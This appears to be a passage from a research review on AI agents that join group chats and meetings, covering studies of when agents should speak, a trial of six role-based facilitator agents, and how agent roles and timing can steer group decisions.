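When there are several agents, a score can also settle who goes first. *Beyond What to Say* mentions a Werewolf system in which agents bid for the chance to speak. A group chat could likewise let only the highest-scoring agent post at each check. This would stop the clumping, but it would be fair only if a 4 from the risk agent means the same as a 4 from the ideas agent.

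### Training a model to stay silent

Another approach is to train the model on examples of when to speak. For *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of group discussions in which an assistant steps in exactly once, after a cue such as a factual mistake. They then trained a model to write the assistant's message at that point and to output a greater-than sign everywhere else. They chose the sign because it has no meaning in conversation, which avoids the problem with "Good". They also tried a version in which a small classifier decides whether to speak and calls the larger model only when it decides to. This version took about a fifth of the time per message.

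The untrained model scored 81.7% on "interruption accuracy", the trained one 96.6% and the small classifier 93.2%. This measure covers only the moments when silence was correct, so a model that never spoke would score 100%.

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, built a larger set of the same kind, with about 216,000 examples from 16,000 model-written conversations. They counted false interruptions, where the model spoke when the script called for silence, and missed interventions, where it stayed silent when the script called for it to speak. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The last two columns apply those rates to the 240 decisions in the earlier example, assuming that 8 call for a message and 232 for silence.

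| Version of the model | False interruptions | Missed interventions | Unwanted messages | Wanted messages posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 12.8% | 170 | 7 of 8 |
| After training on examples | 4.4% | 52.1% | 10 | 4 of 8 |
| After further training with rewards | 22.7% | 18.6% | 53 | 6 or 7 of 8 |

Training on examples made the model cautious, and it missed about half of the moments when it should have spoken. Training with rewards, where the model tries out choices and gets a score for each, recovered most of those moments but also caused many more interruptions. Because the model should stay silent at nearly every decision, even a low rate of false interruptions adds up. The most cautious version would still post about 14 messages, 10 of them unwanted.

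This is only a rough guide because Nama and colleagues tested one general-purpose assistant, with no roles, in a synthetic chat. The model decided whether to speak after each message, and an intervention counted as "wanted" if another model's script had the assistant speak there. A bigger model doesn't seem to solve the problem, since one with 70 billion parameters still missed 48.8% of the interventions after the same training on examples.

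### How well current models judge the moment

The best test so far of when an agent should speak is PITCH, a benchmark built from real conversations. To create it, Wang, Yu and colleagues (*When Should AI Chime In?*, 2026) had 89 people chat in groups of two to four, either about a research question or to plan something such as a trip. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that an AI agent could usefully have added. Each member of the group then marked the best point in the chat for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

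The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live version, a model saw the chat one message at a time and decided at each point whether to post a prepared message. Its first "yes" was final. In an easier version, it could also see the next five messages, and in the easiest it saw the whole chat before choosing. People recruited online, who hadn't been in the conversations, also did the live version.

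| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's best point | Within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five messages ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models are good at choosing when to speak with hindsight, but they are often too early when they have to decide live. In live conversations, 46.4% of their choices came before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended. On average, the models posted 27% of the way through a conversation, while the participants' own choices averaged 49%. The outsiders were also too early 39.7% of the time, though this baseline is a little uncertain because Wang and colleagues report 192 outsider choices in the main text and 331 in an appendix.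 The average model did worse than the outsiders, but the best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched a best point 32.8% of the time, well above the outsiders' rate.

The models probably speak too early partly because of how the test works. If the right moment is 25 messages away, a model has to output "no" 25 times in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time at each message would still speak too early in just over half of such cases. A timer that checks every 30 seconds creates the same problem.

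Another possible cause is that the models treated relevance as enough reason to speak, as their written reasoning suggests. When Wang and colleagues sorted the justifications for speaking, they found that the models argued that the message fitted the current topic in 92.8% of them and considered waiting for a later moment in 0.14%. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models that they held information that could help the group, but the researchers didn't test other wordings.

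The participants didn't fully agree about timing. They all picked the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% they all found at least one point acceptable. There is often a stretch of several messages in which nobody would mind the agent speaking, even though a designer can't aim for a single perfect moment.

PITCH provides little evidence on whether an agent with nothing useful to add would keep quiet, because participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgments. It also covers facts, not objections or proposals. A group can return to hotel prices that someone mentions too soon, but an objection raised too soon may lead the group to drop an idea before anyone has looked for its benefits.

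*Speak for Me* (2026) studies agents that stand in for an absent person at a meeting, and their main failure is staying silent when they should speak. A model in PITCH already has a finished message and only has to choose when to deliver it, whereas a stand-in has to detect when, in a long meeting, the absent person would have had something to say. Agents can therefore err toward silence as well as talking, so a designer has to test the particular set-up rather than correct for a general bias toward talking.

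### Jarvis, an agent that waits

An agent can time its contributions much better when it has a narrow job. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a spoken agent that joins video meetings after reading a document the group will discuss. At each turn, a model checks whether somebody has got a fact from the document wrong or needs one that nobody has supplied, and the software keeps a list of these problems. The agent speaks only if the model flags the same problem a second time and a separate check finds that the participants haven't dealt with it themselves. It then waits for about two seconds of silence, or raises a virtual hand and waits for permission.

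Oh and colleagues tested the decision rule on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers, with 24 planted events in each. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where the speakers answered their own question or corrected their own mistake. It spoke up on 91% of the questions that nobody answered and 77% of the errors that nobody corrected. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, it stayed silent for only 16% of the mistakes that people went on to correct. Both versions used the same small language model, so the improvement came from the rule and the check.

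The results held up fairly well with people. In 14 live sessions with 23 participants, Jarvis decided to step in 164 times, and 85% of those decisions came within two turns of the problem. All but one of the interventions were correct or partly correct. A member of the research team led every session and planted errors, which could have been easier to catch than accidental ones. Jarvis acted on both kinds at similar rates, catching 52 of 84 planted errors and 19 of 32 accidental ones.

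Ten participants preferred the version of Jarvis that raised its hand, five preferred the one that spoke without doing so, and eight said it depended. Raising a hand gives the group control over timing but causes delays. In ten cases, nearly all of them with hand-raising, someone had already supplied the correction by the time Jarvis could speak, so it only repeated what the group knew.

Jarvis can check the document to see whether there is a problem and whether someone has fixed it. Most role agents can't check their concerns this way. A risk agent, for example, has no definitive way to tell whether five trustees have thought enough about running out of volunteers. It could still use Jarvis's delay, holding a risk back for two checks and dropping it if a trustee brings it up in the meantime. The group would have fewer messages to read, and the trustees would get a chance to find the risk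 themselves.

### How a schedule can favour one role

Suppose the library's designer sets the software to call on the ideas agent whenever the chat goes quiet for twenty seconds, and on the risk agent every five minutes. In half an hour, the risk agent gets at most six chances to speak, while the ideas agent might get thirty. Even if both prompts are fair, the trustees could hear several times as many ideas as risks.

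The timing of those chances matters too. People often go quiet when they have run out of objections, so a pause can mean that the group is close to agreeing. An ideas agent that speaks at every pause will tend to raise a new option at that point. The trustees then have to discuss it or turn it down, and a trial that was about to win approval may run out of time. PTFA's inactivity trigger leans somewhat this way, because it prompts people for suggestions or elaboration and never for a decision. If a designer tied the risk agent to pauses instead, the group would hear a new objection each time it was ready to say yes.

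The order in which the software calls on the agents can affect how often each one posts. At each check, the software might ask six agents one at a time and post the first real message it gets. If each agent would speak half the time, the first in the list posts at 50% of the checks and the sixth at under 2%. If each would speak only 10% of the time, the gap is much smaller, at 10% against about 6%.

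Under the same timer and the same threshold, the black hat will probably talk more than the white hat, because there is nearly always another risk to mention, while a group that already has the facts right leaves the white hat with nothing to add. A designer can give the black hat a higher threshold, but that choice roughly determines how many risks the group will hear about. If new messages trigger the agents and their own posts count as new messages, one post from a talkative agent also gives all the others another chance to reply.

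Nama and colleagues warn that models with a better sense of when to speak could be used to influence conversations strategically. A schedule can do this even if the model has no such skill, and it is harder to notice than a loaded sentence in a situational prompt. The trustees can reread everything the ideas agent posted, but they can't see how rarely the software called on the risk agent or how often that agent replied PASS.

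## A trial of six role agents with 48 people

Gu and colleagues tested their six role agents on 48 people recruited at a university through lecture announcements, departmental emails and posters. All but one were aged 18 to 34. The researchers divided them into 16 groups of three, each with at least two genders and two levels of English, although 69% of participants described themselves as fluent or native speakers.

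Each group held two 20-minute text chats, usually one to choose an activity to do together and one to choose a film. The six role agents could take part in one chat, and in the other the software posted the same three messages to every group. The first opened the chat, asked for a consensus and told people to start with ideas. The second, at ten minutes, suggested reconsidering the ideas they already had. The third, at 17 minutes, announced that three minutes remained and asked anyone still undecided to "make a decision as soon as possible."

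Eight groups had the role agents first and eight had the fixed messages first, according to the appendix of the preprint that Gu and colleagues posted in March 2025. The role agents also joined eight chats about films and eight about activities, so a difference between the two set-ups is unlikely to come from the topic or from people getting tired. (The appendix lists one group with the same topic twice, which may be a typing error.)

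### How much the agents wrote

The 32 chats contained 1,669 posts and 16,656 words, of which "the facilitator" contributed 217 posts and 3,459 words. Those totals pool both kinds of chat, so they probably include the fixed messages, and Gu and colleagues don't report the role agents' share. Each of 16 chats had three fixed messages totalling 70 words, which makes 48 posts and 1,120 words. If the facilitator's totals include these, the role agents wrote the other 169 posts and 2,339 words.

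| | Posts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| People, both kinds of chat | 1,452 | 13,197 |
| Facilitators, both kinds of chat | 217 | 3,459 |
| Fixed messages (estimate) | 48 | 1,120 |
| Role agents (estimate) | 169 | 2,339 |

By this estimate, the six agents together posted 10 or 11 times per chat, averaging about 14 words per post. The estimate assumes that the software posted all 48 fixed messages and that the researchers included them in the total of 217 posts. If the researchers left them out, the role agents wrote all 217, or 13 to 14 per chat.

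If people also wrote the same amount in both kinds of chat, the agents supplied about 19% of the posts and 26% of the words in the chats they joined. That second assumption is less certain, because people may write less when agents write more.

A single AI facilitator can take up as much of a chat as PTFA's agents did. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran 432 chats of up to ten minutes, each with three people and one facilitator using prompts the researchers had written for each task. On average, the facilitator posted 5.3 messages and the participants posted 21.6, so the facilitator posted about 20% of the total. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that PTFA's problems had more to do with what its agents posted, and when, than with how much they posted.

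### What the hats did well

Gu and colleagues read the transcripts and identified four kinds of useful contribution, each from particular hats.

The white hat supplied facts, such as how long a film was, when people asked for them or mentioned that they didn't know. Nearly all were correct. The exception was a theatre production that it said had yet to open when the run had already started. Gu and colleagues attribute this error to the cut-off date of the model's training data rather than to fabrication. The cause matters to a developer, but either kind of error would have misled a group planning an evening out.

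The red hat asked people how they felt about the suggestions. This was useful because the participants mostly said little beyond whether they liked an idea. Gu and colleagues say the questions helped people make better-informed decisions and think of ideas that suited them better, but they didn't measure either effect. The red hat also sometimes posted its own analysis of what someone had written, including an emotional reading of a comment with no emotion in it. The published paper lists one post of this kind as an example of constructive behaviour and another as an example of a problem.

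The yellow and black hats pointed out strengths and weaknesses of suggestions in more depth than people usually did on their own. They usually expanded on a positive or negative point a participant had already made. That makes them less intrusive than an agent that raises its own objections, but it also gives extra weight to whichever participant commented.

The green hat offered new suggestions, which groups often liked and went on to choose. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 groups chose an agent's idea, though that is probably the most important number the trial could have produced. When the topic was an activity, the model tended to combine and extend earlier suggestions. Some people liked the results, while others joked about how many components it kept adding.

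The blue hat doesn't appear among the useful contributions at all.

### Requests for ideas until the end

One failure was that the green and blue hats never moved on to the second phase in their prompts, reaching agreement, and kept asking for suggestions until the 20 minutes were up. They asked people who were already making suggestions, people who were trying to agree, and people who had said that they had agreed and were happy. In one chat, a run of these requests began four minutes before the end, a minute before a group with the fixed messages would have received its reminder to decide.

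On this point, three fixed messages sent on a timer did better than six language-model agents. The messages did not depend on what anyone had written, so they could have told a group to hurry up when it had already finished, but they did move from ideas to a decision. Gu and colleagues conclude that a facilitator needs to be aware of phases and times, which suggests that their agents often couldn't track how late in the session it was.

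People often ignored the inappropriate requests, which limited the damage. In one discussion, however, the three participants had already reached a consensus when the agents posted more suggestions. The new ideas split their preferences, and they didn't have enough time left to agree unanimously on anything else.

This is the clearest case in the trial of agents changing an outcome for the worse, but it is one chat out of 16, and Gu and colleagues don't name the options or say how many minutes remained. In a chat with a fixed end, an agent that reopens a decision has to leave time to make another one, and these agents had no rule for that. With another ten minutes, reopening the decision might have been defensible, since an agreement dropped so easily may not have been worth much and the agents may have shown people something they preferred.

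Gu and colleagues report only whether people agreed with the consensus their group had reached, not how often groups in each kind of chat failed to reach one. That figure would be useful because the agents may have helped some groups that would otherwise have been stuck. If so, one broken agreement would have to be weighed against several that the agents made possible.

### Too quiet and too talkative

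The agents' timing was erratic as well. In one chat, none of them posted anything for the first eight minutes. With a check every 30 seconds, about 16 checks in a row produced no visible message. When an agent finally posted, it announced the start of the discussion, although the participants had already come up with many ideas. The agents also sometimes ignored direct questions.

At other times the agents responded after every comment, usually to ask for more suggestions, so people had no chance to develop the ideas they already had. The 30-second timer may have made this more likely, because it ran nearly one check for each human post. People wrote about 45 posts per chat on average, or one every 26 seconds.

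Two later systems address these failures in different ways. *Ethics Training Agents* puts the phases in code. Its facilitator stops collecting first ideas after 90 seconds and tells the group to wrap up once a stage has run for nine minutes. In a trial with 15 groups, each made up of three students and three agents with fixed ethical stances, participants said that the facilitator kept the discussion on schedule, though some disliked waiting for a turn to speak. Coding the schedule prevents the system from leaving out the second phase, but it can also cut off a useful exchange.

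Liu and colleagues left the decision to the model but had it learn 53 written rules from transcripts of earlier chats, including some against re-checking agreements the group had already made. In 462 new chats, the facilitator with these rules posted 24.7% fewer messages than the one with the original prompts, and people's ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. However, groups didn't agree more often. When choosing a charity, 83.8% reached a unanimous decision, compared with 88.2% under the original prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison was also between separate rounds of recruitment. Because the study used a single facilitator with no stance to defend, the rules might work less well for a green hat, whose only job is to make suggestions.

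### Two accounts of the ratings

After each chat, participants filled in a short survey with seven-point answers, including a question about how far the facilitator had helped the group reach a consensus. Gu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 16 March 2025 and revised it on 22 October 2025 under the PTFA title. The preprint and the published version report the same number of groups, posts and words but describe the answers to the consensus question differently.

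In the preprint, people reacted positively to the fixed messages. Their ratings of the role agents varied much more, although Gu and colleagues call these ratings "positive to neutral overall." A reader would conclude that the fixed messages did better.

In the published version, Gu and colleagues put the positive reaction to the role agents at slightly above 50% and to the fixed messages at slightly below 50%, and call both ratings mixed. But in the discussion section, they still call the fixed messages "well-received" and say that opinions of the role agents were more mixed.

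Neither version's text gives the number of people who chose each answer, and neither version reports a statistical test. Both accounts could be roughly true if many people were neutral about the fixed messages. Slightly under half would then have rated the fixed messages positively and few would have objected to them, while the role agents would have pleased a few more people and annoyed a lot more. This explanation is a guess. With 48 participants, "slightly above" and "slightly below" half could also differ by only two or three people, which would be far too few to show that either set-up was better.

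The versions do agree on the other two questions. People were generally positive about using the platform and about the consensus they reached, but less positive about both when the role agents took part. Gu and colleagues blame the agents' bad timing and failure to change phase. Their explanation fits the transcripts, but the survey questions they report didn't cover people's reasons.

### What the trial leaves open

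Both kinds of chat had some facilitation, so the trial can't show whether the groups would have done better on their own. The fixed messages also steered people mildly, by telling them when to produce ideas and when to stop.

*Ethics Training Agents*, which also had no control condition, explains why a human-only comparison is hard to set up. If three people and three agents are compared with three people alone, the groups differ in size as well as make-up. If they are compared with six people, the size is the same, but the result depends on how talkative the designer has made the agents. Such a comparison would need careful interpretation, but the PTFA trial would still have benefited from a condition with three people and no agent messages, since its 16 groups were willing to chat twice.

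The trial also switched on all six roles at once, so it provides no evidence on how a subset would work, such as one that kept the white hat's facts but dropped the green hat's late suggestions. Because the survey asked about "the facilitator" as a whole, it doesn't show which hats people liked. The role agents also posted three or four times as often as the fixed messages appeared, and they responded to what people wrote, so any difference in ratings could come from the number of messages or their responsiveness rather than the roles.

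The topics were deliberately trivial so that people could easily take part. Participants had little at stake in discussing a film, for example, and because the topics had no right answers, the trial could not show whether the agents improved decisions. People with more at stake might ignore bad interventions more firmly, or they might take a black hat's warnings much more seriously. The participants were also young, mostly comfortable in English and all recruited at a university, and they used the system for 20 minutes. A committee that met with the same agents every week might learn to ignore the green hat.

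The useful and harmful patterns come from the researchers' own reading of the transcripts, who describe them with words such as "often" and "regularly" instead of counts. In the preprint, they promised to release the dataset once the paper was accepted. The dataset includes the time of each post and the hat behind each agent's post, so one could use it to work out how much each hat wrote, how often a group chose an agent's idea, and whether people turned to the agents instead of each other. In *Ethics Training Agents*, students put 59 of their 74 questions (79.7%) to agents, compared with the 60% predicted from the number of agents and people available.

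The system is old by now. A screenshot of one chat is dated 28 October 2024, and neither version of the paper names the model. The agents ran on OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 August 2026 as its removal date. Anyone who wants to repeat the trial will have to rebuild the agents on another service and a newer model. That model might well keep better track of time, or it might only word its requests for more ideas better.

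## What counts as steering

A definition of steering has to separate the effect of new information from the effect of how an agent raises it. In the trial by Gu and colleagues, the six role agents supplied facts and ideas that the three fixed messages didn't. If groups had chosen different films in the two kinds of chat, nobody could have told whether the new information or the way the agents raised it had changed their minds.

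Steering is the difference in what groups say or decide when two agent set-ups give them the same information. A set-up includes the role prompts, the situational prompts, the triggers and the number of agents. Information means the facts, arguments and options that reach the group.

Suppose many library boards are each deciding whether to approve a trial of Sunday opening, and researchers give every board the same sheet of four risks and four benefits. Half the boards, chosen at random, get a risk agent that brings up only the four risks in the chat. The other half get an agent that brings up all eight points in random order. If 45% of boards with the risk agent approve the trial and 60% of the others do, the risk agent has steered boards away from the trial by 15 percentage points relative to the other agent.

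The comparison has to be relative because every set-up has some influence. Even in a chat without agents, the most talkative trustee may decide what the board discusses. The figure also describes the set-up, not any single board. Nobody can run the same meeting twice, so a board that rejected the trial can't tell whether it would have approved the trial with the other agent. An average can also hide steering. An agent that repeats whatever the first speaker proposes will push some boards toward the trial and others away from it, and the approval rate may not change.

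The sheet is needed because role agents choose which points to raise. Without it, boards with the risk agent would know less about the benefits, which would explain part of the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that even accurate information can influence people through selection. For example, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. If only one set of groups has the full list of points, this definition can't separate the effect of a one-sided selection from that of ordinary informing. That is a weakness, but the alternative is to count every fact that changes a decision as steering.

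### Informing, persuading, facilitating and manipulating

Suppose the white-hat agent posts a film's length and the group drops the film. If they drop it because it's too long, the agent has informed them, as a line on a fact sheet would have. But if they drop it only because the post arrived just as they were about to vote, the agent has steered them through its timing.

A debater agent steers trustees to the extent that it gains their support by speaking last or by having a second agent agree with it. Giving them reasons to prefer an option is persuasion, so an agent that wins them over with an argument that would have worked just as well on paper hasn't steered them.

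Facilitators influence groups as well, and their profession treats this as a risk to manage. In its *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), the International Association of Facilitators asks members to be impartial about content and "vigilant to minimize our influence on group outcomes." It also acknowledges that anything a facilitator does may affect the process. Facilitators may offer information the group must have, but only after explaining the change of role. An agent with a stance can't meet the standard of impartiality, though a clear label at least lets people know what the stance is. PTFA's blue hat moves from process to content whenever it fills in the "key point", as its prompt directs, but the prompt doesn't tell it to announce the change.

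Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers haven't agreed on one account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with rational persuasion and with coercion, and sorts most accounts of it into three groups, which treat it as trickery, as pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason. Writers on AI often emphasise secrecy. For instance, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

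Steering requires none of those four. A risk agent can steer a board openly, under its own name, for a designer who only wants a good decision, and the board may be better off for it. But some steering is also manipulation. A designer who secretly wanted the Sunday trial to fail could have the ideas agent speak at every pause so that the board ran out of time. Five agents that press one person to agree might count as manipulation on a pressure account, as open peer pressure does, even though the person can see what they are doing.

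Leaving intention out of the definition also makes steering possible to measure, because researchers can compare two sets of groups without settling what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything. Accounts of manipulation have more trouble with systems that may lack intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever sells more. It could end up with tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One possible response is that the tricks aren't manipulation because nobody intended them. Another is that the algorithm manipulates people if its designer took too little care to prevent it, a standard that could cover quite a few role prompts.

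### Domination, redirection and pressure

Steering takes three main forms, and each needs its own measure.

| Form | What the agents change | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Who supplies the talk, wording or ideas | Agents' share of turns and words, and of the wording and ideas in the result | People who write little but still make the decision |
| Redirection | The topic, the options or the decision | Options under discussion, choices or allocations, compared across set-ups | Shifts in opposite directions that cancel out |
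| Pressure | Whether people feel free to disagree | Ratings of how far people felt they had to agree | Pressure that people don't notice or won't admit |

Counting turns and counting words can give very different measures of how much an agent dominates a discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, counted both in five-minute chats among three people and a facilitator. When the facilitator ran on Claude 4.5 Haiku, it took 14% of the turns but wrote 65% of the words. To judge whether agents talk too much, it's more useful to check how much the people write under each set-up than to use an equal share per speaker as the limit. An equal share would allow six agents in a chat with three people to do two thirds of the talking.

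To measure influence on wording and ideas, researchers have to look at what the group ends up with. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents describe an abstract shape to each other in random pairs for 40 rounds, and shared descriptions emerged. They separately estimated how much the agents had contributed to the final vocabulary and to the clusters of meaning behind it, then divided the contribution to meaning by the contribution to vocabulary. A ratio below 1 means that the agents influenced the wording more than the ideas. The distinction matters because trustees, for example, might well object if an agent had supplied the reasons for their decision, though few would mind if it had only worded it.

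The best way to measure redirection is to record each person's preference privately before and after the discussion. Parisi and colleagues did this with charity donations, and facilitators shifted some allocations even though groups agreed no more with a facilitator than without one. An agreement score therefore can't show whether agents have redirected a group.

Song and colleagues measured pressure by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, statements such as "I felt that I had to agree with the opinion of the agent(s)." They used separate statements to measure informational influence, such as whether the agents' opinions had influenced the person's decision. A secret ballot would also help, because someone who agrees in the chat and then votes the other way was probably trying to fit in.

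### Four hard cases

An agent in the green-hat role suggests a new idea, a horror comedy, and all three people like and choose it. To find out whether the agent steered them, researchers could give other groups the same suggestion on a list at the start. If those groups choose the film just as often, the agent only informed people. If groups choose it far more often when an agent proposes it during a pause, the extra choices come from steering, even if everyone is pleased with the film.

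In one of PTFA's chats, agents raised new ideas late and split a group that had already agreed on a film. If the same ideas would not have split the group in the fifth minute, the timing made the difference and the agents redirected the group. This holds even if one of the late ideas was better than the agreed film.

The fixed message at 17 minutes included both the fact that three minutes remained and a request to decide as soon as possible. An on-screen clock would give the fact without the request. If groups that get the message settle for the leading option more often than groups with a clock, the request has steered them. Most people would probably welcome the request, so steering isn't always a fault.

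Five agents running on the same model aren't independent sources. If all five make the same argument and trustees become more confident than they would after hearing it once, the agents have steered them.

People seem prone to this mistake. Across the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from a single original source as in one that came from several independent sources. This was true even right after they had said that independent sources were more believable. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found the same when people saw only a few claims, but independent sources had more influence as the number of claims grew.

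Repetition can also sway people when it comes from a single speaker. In experiments with 718 people, *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio) found that repeated news headlines seemed truer, and by a similar amount whether one person or several had shared them. This suggests that one agent repeating itself could have much the same effect as five agents making the same point, although the experiments tested headlines rather than arguments about what a group should do.

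### Steering that nobody intends

There is a simple argument that role agents will tend to steer groups even if their designer is careful and honest:

1. A role fixes what kind of point an agent raises.
2. A trigger fixes when the agent raises it.
3. What comes up in a discussion, and when, affects what the group chooses.

If roles fix which points agents raise and triggers fix when they speak, a designer who changes either can change the group's decision without changing its information, whether or not the designer means to. "Fix" is a little strong, since agents sometimes stop following their roles and a model can stay silent when triggered. But the argument still holds if roles and triggers only make agents more likely to raise some points than others, and to speak at some moments than others.

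### Whether balanced roles cancel out

The best objection to the premise about roles is that a designer can balance them. If a risk agent argues against Sunday opening and a benefits agent argues for it, their effects should cancel out, much as those of opposing lawyers do in court.

This works better for which way the agents push than for which issues they raise. If both agents keep returning to volunteers, the trustees will decide on that basis and may never discuss the £4,000. Agents that share a model are likely to share such habits. In the description game, Chen and colleagues found that before anyone had interacted, agents' descriptions were much closer to each other than people's were. Those agents had no opposing roles, so the result shows similar wording more than similar opinions. But a benefits agent and a risk agent may still agree on which issues matter.

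Keeping to a role could also add to an agent's influence. In groups where a third of the members were agents, Chen and colleagues told some agents to hold more firmly to their own descriptions. The ratio of these agents' influence on meaning to their influence on vocabulary rose from 0.60 to 1.30, and the group's final descriptions became 9.6% less similar. Two agents that keep to opposing roles might leave the trustees further apart and with less room for their own ideas, even if neither side gains votes.

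### Whether people just ignore the agents

A trigger determines when an agent posts, but people can ignore the post. Participants in the PTFA trial often ignored badly timed requests for ideas, so the timing arguably matters little.

But they didn't ignore everything, as the group whose agreement fell apart shows. Resistance to agents may also fade. Chen and colleagues report that people at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then gradually gave in as the agents' wording came closer to the group's. An agent that keeps posting useless requests could have the opposite effect, since people might learn to skip its messages.

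An early message can matter even if people ignore everything after it. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) ran discussions in Geneva about political rights for foreigners and varied whether participants had to take a position at the outset. Opinions changed most among participants who didn't have to. An agent that asks all five trustees for their view in the first minute might make them less likely to change their minds. This isn't always bad, because the Geneva groups that changed most also showed no measurable learning, deliberated poorly and were strongly influenced by one another.

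### Whether human facilitators do the same

The most serious objection is that the topics raised and their timing also affect the decision in every meeting with a human facilitator. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* suggests that the same group might produce entirely different recommendations if a psychologist led it instead of a sociologist. That is only a conjecture, but experiments have examined the question.

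Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, had 107 students at Yale discuss their coursework in small groups before a binding vote. Neutral moderators read out three statements without an opinion, and others read out three that favoured one option. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for a long final paper over a series of short ones. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised that share by about 20 percentage points, even though they complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. Because these moderators endorsed an option and also argued for it, the result mixes steering with persuasion.

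A procedural rule in the same experiment comes closer to pure steering. Randomly chosen groups had to let everyone speak before anyone spoke twice. The rule contained no information about coursework, yet it raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points in the first discussion. It had no clear effect in the second discussion, which was about exams and where hardly anyone held the minority view.

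Evidence from outside universities is mixed. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, 2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that assigned discussion leaders at random. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in results. But Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no sign of facilitator effects when they had Tanzanian voters discuss how to spend gas revenues. So even if the argument for unintended steering is sound, the effect could be small.

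Human facilitators can also be much worse than a badly worded prompt. One of the two researchers behind the Yale experiment had watched moderators in Porto Alegre, Brazil, shout at and threaten participants during budget meetings. The study by Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether their agents steered groups more or less than a person would have.

People steer groups too, but that doesn't excuse a designer who could reduce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and uses this as cover to knock a rival for a job out of the door. He could have avoided that push. Likewise, a designer who keeps a trigger because it favours one role could have avoided that steering.

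Role agents also differ from human facilitators in scale. A facilitator who worries too much about risk affects only the groups they lead, and another may worry too little. If a thousand library boards use the same risk agent, its prompt may push most of them in the same direction.

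## When agents take over the talk

Agents can dominate a discussion by writing so much that people spend their time reading, or by keeping to the same words and ideas for so long that people start using them too. Volume is easy to notice and fairly easy to limit, but consistency is harder to spot because even an agent that posts one short sentence every few minutes can shape how everyone talks.

### Volume

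Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, compared 37 teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and one agent running on GPT-4o. Each team had 20 minutes of text chat for the NASA Moon Survival Task, in which people rank equipment for a crew stranded on the Moon. They scored how unevenly each team shared the talk, from 0 if everyone contributed equally to 1 if one member did everything. The teams with an agent shared turns slightly more evenly than the all-human teams (0.20 against 0.28, which could be chance), but shared words much less evenly (0.64 against 0.39). Choi and Nixon cite earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human ones. At that rate, one agent in a team of three writes about two thirds of the words while taking an ordinary number of turns.

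The agent wrote a lot, but the team didn't seem to use much of it. Software checked the next few messages after each post for similar content and for phrases of agreement. People's posts scored 0.11 for content and 0.84 for agreement, while the agent's scored 0.05 and 0.25. This comparison may understate the agent's influence. The agent often agreed with people, which raised their scores, but people rarely said they agreed with it. A team may also accept an agent's suggestion without discussing it, which would look like indifference. When Choi and Nixon tried the measures on model-written chats in which everyone ignored one speaker's ideas, neither measure clearly identified that speaker.

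When one person talks with several agents, the agents contribute most of the discussion even if each contributes only as much as the person. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), one person brainstormed with three to seven agents. Each agent contributed about as much as the person did, so the person supplied 26.7% of the contributions.

Agents that write a lot don't necessarily make people write less. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), the median learner posted 10 messages in groups without agents, 12 with a supportive AI teammate and 11 with a contrarian one, differences small enough to be due to chance. How evenly learners shared the talk also varied little across the three conditions. These results give some support to the assumption, used in the estimate for the six-hat trial, that people wrote as much with the agents as without them. If that assumption holds, the agents'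 messages add to what people write, and the burden on people is mostly extra reading.

*Ethics Training Agents* took several steps to keep its agents from taking over the discussion. It added a delay around each agent's message, which at first imitated a human typing speed of 60 words a minute. Pilot testers found this too slow, so the final version used 150. It also capped messages at 150 characters and had each agent volunteer to speak about half the time. Even so, one of the 45 students in the main study said that the AI spoke too quickly for them to process, and caught up by reading the facilitator agent's summaries. That's a sensible way to use summaries, but it gives the agent that writes them a lot of influence over what people remember.

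Asking people whether the agents talk too much may not help to find the right level. The designers set agents to volunteer anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and pilot testers called every setting appropriate.

Students preferred to question the agents partly because they worried that a follow-up question might sound confrontational to a person. One student recalled wanting to ask about an opinion that a person and an agent had both expressed. The student asked the agent because it was easier, and got about 80% of the answer they wanted. Students said they talked to each other less as a result. This may well be true, but the study had no human-only groups for comparison, so it can't show how much less.

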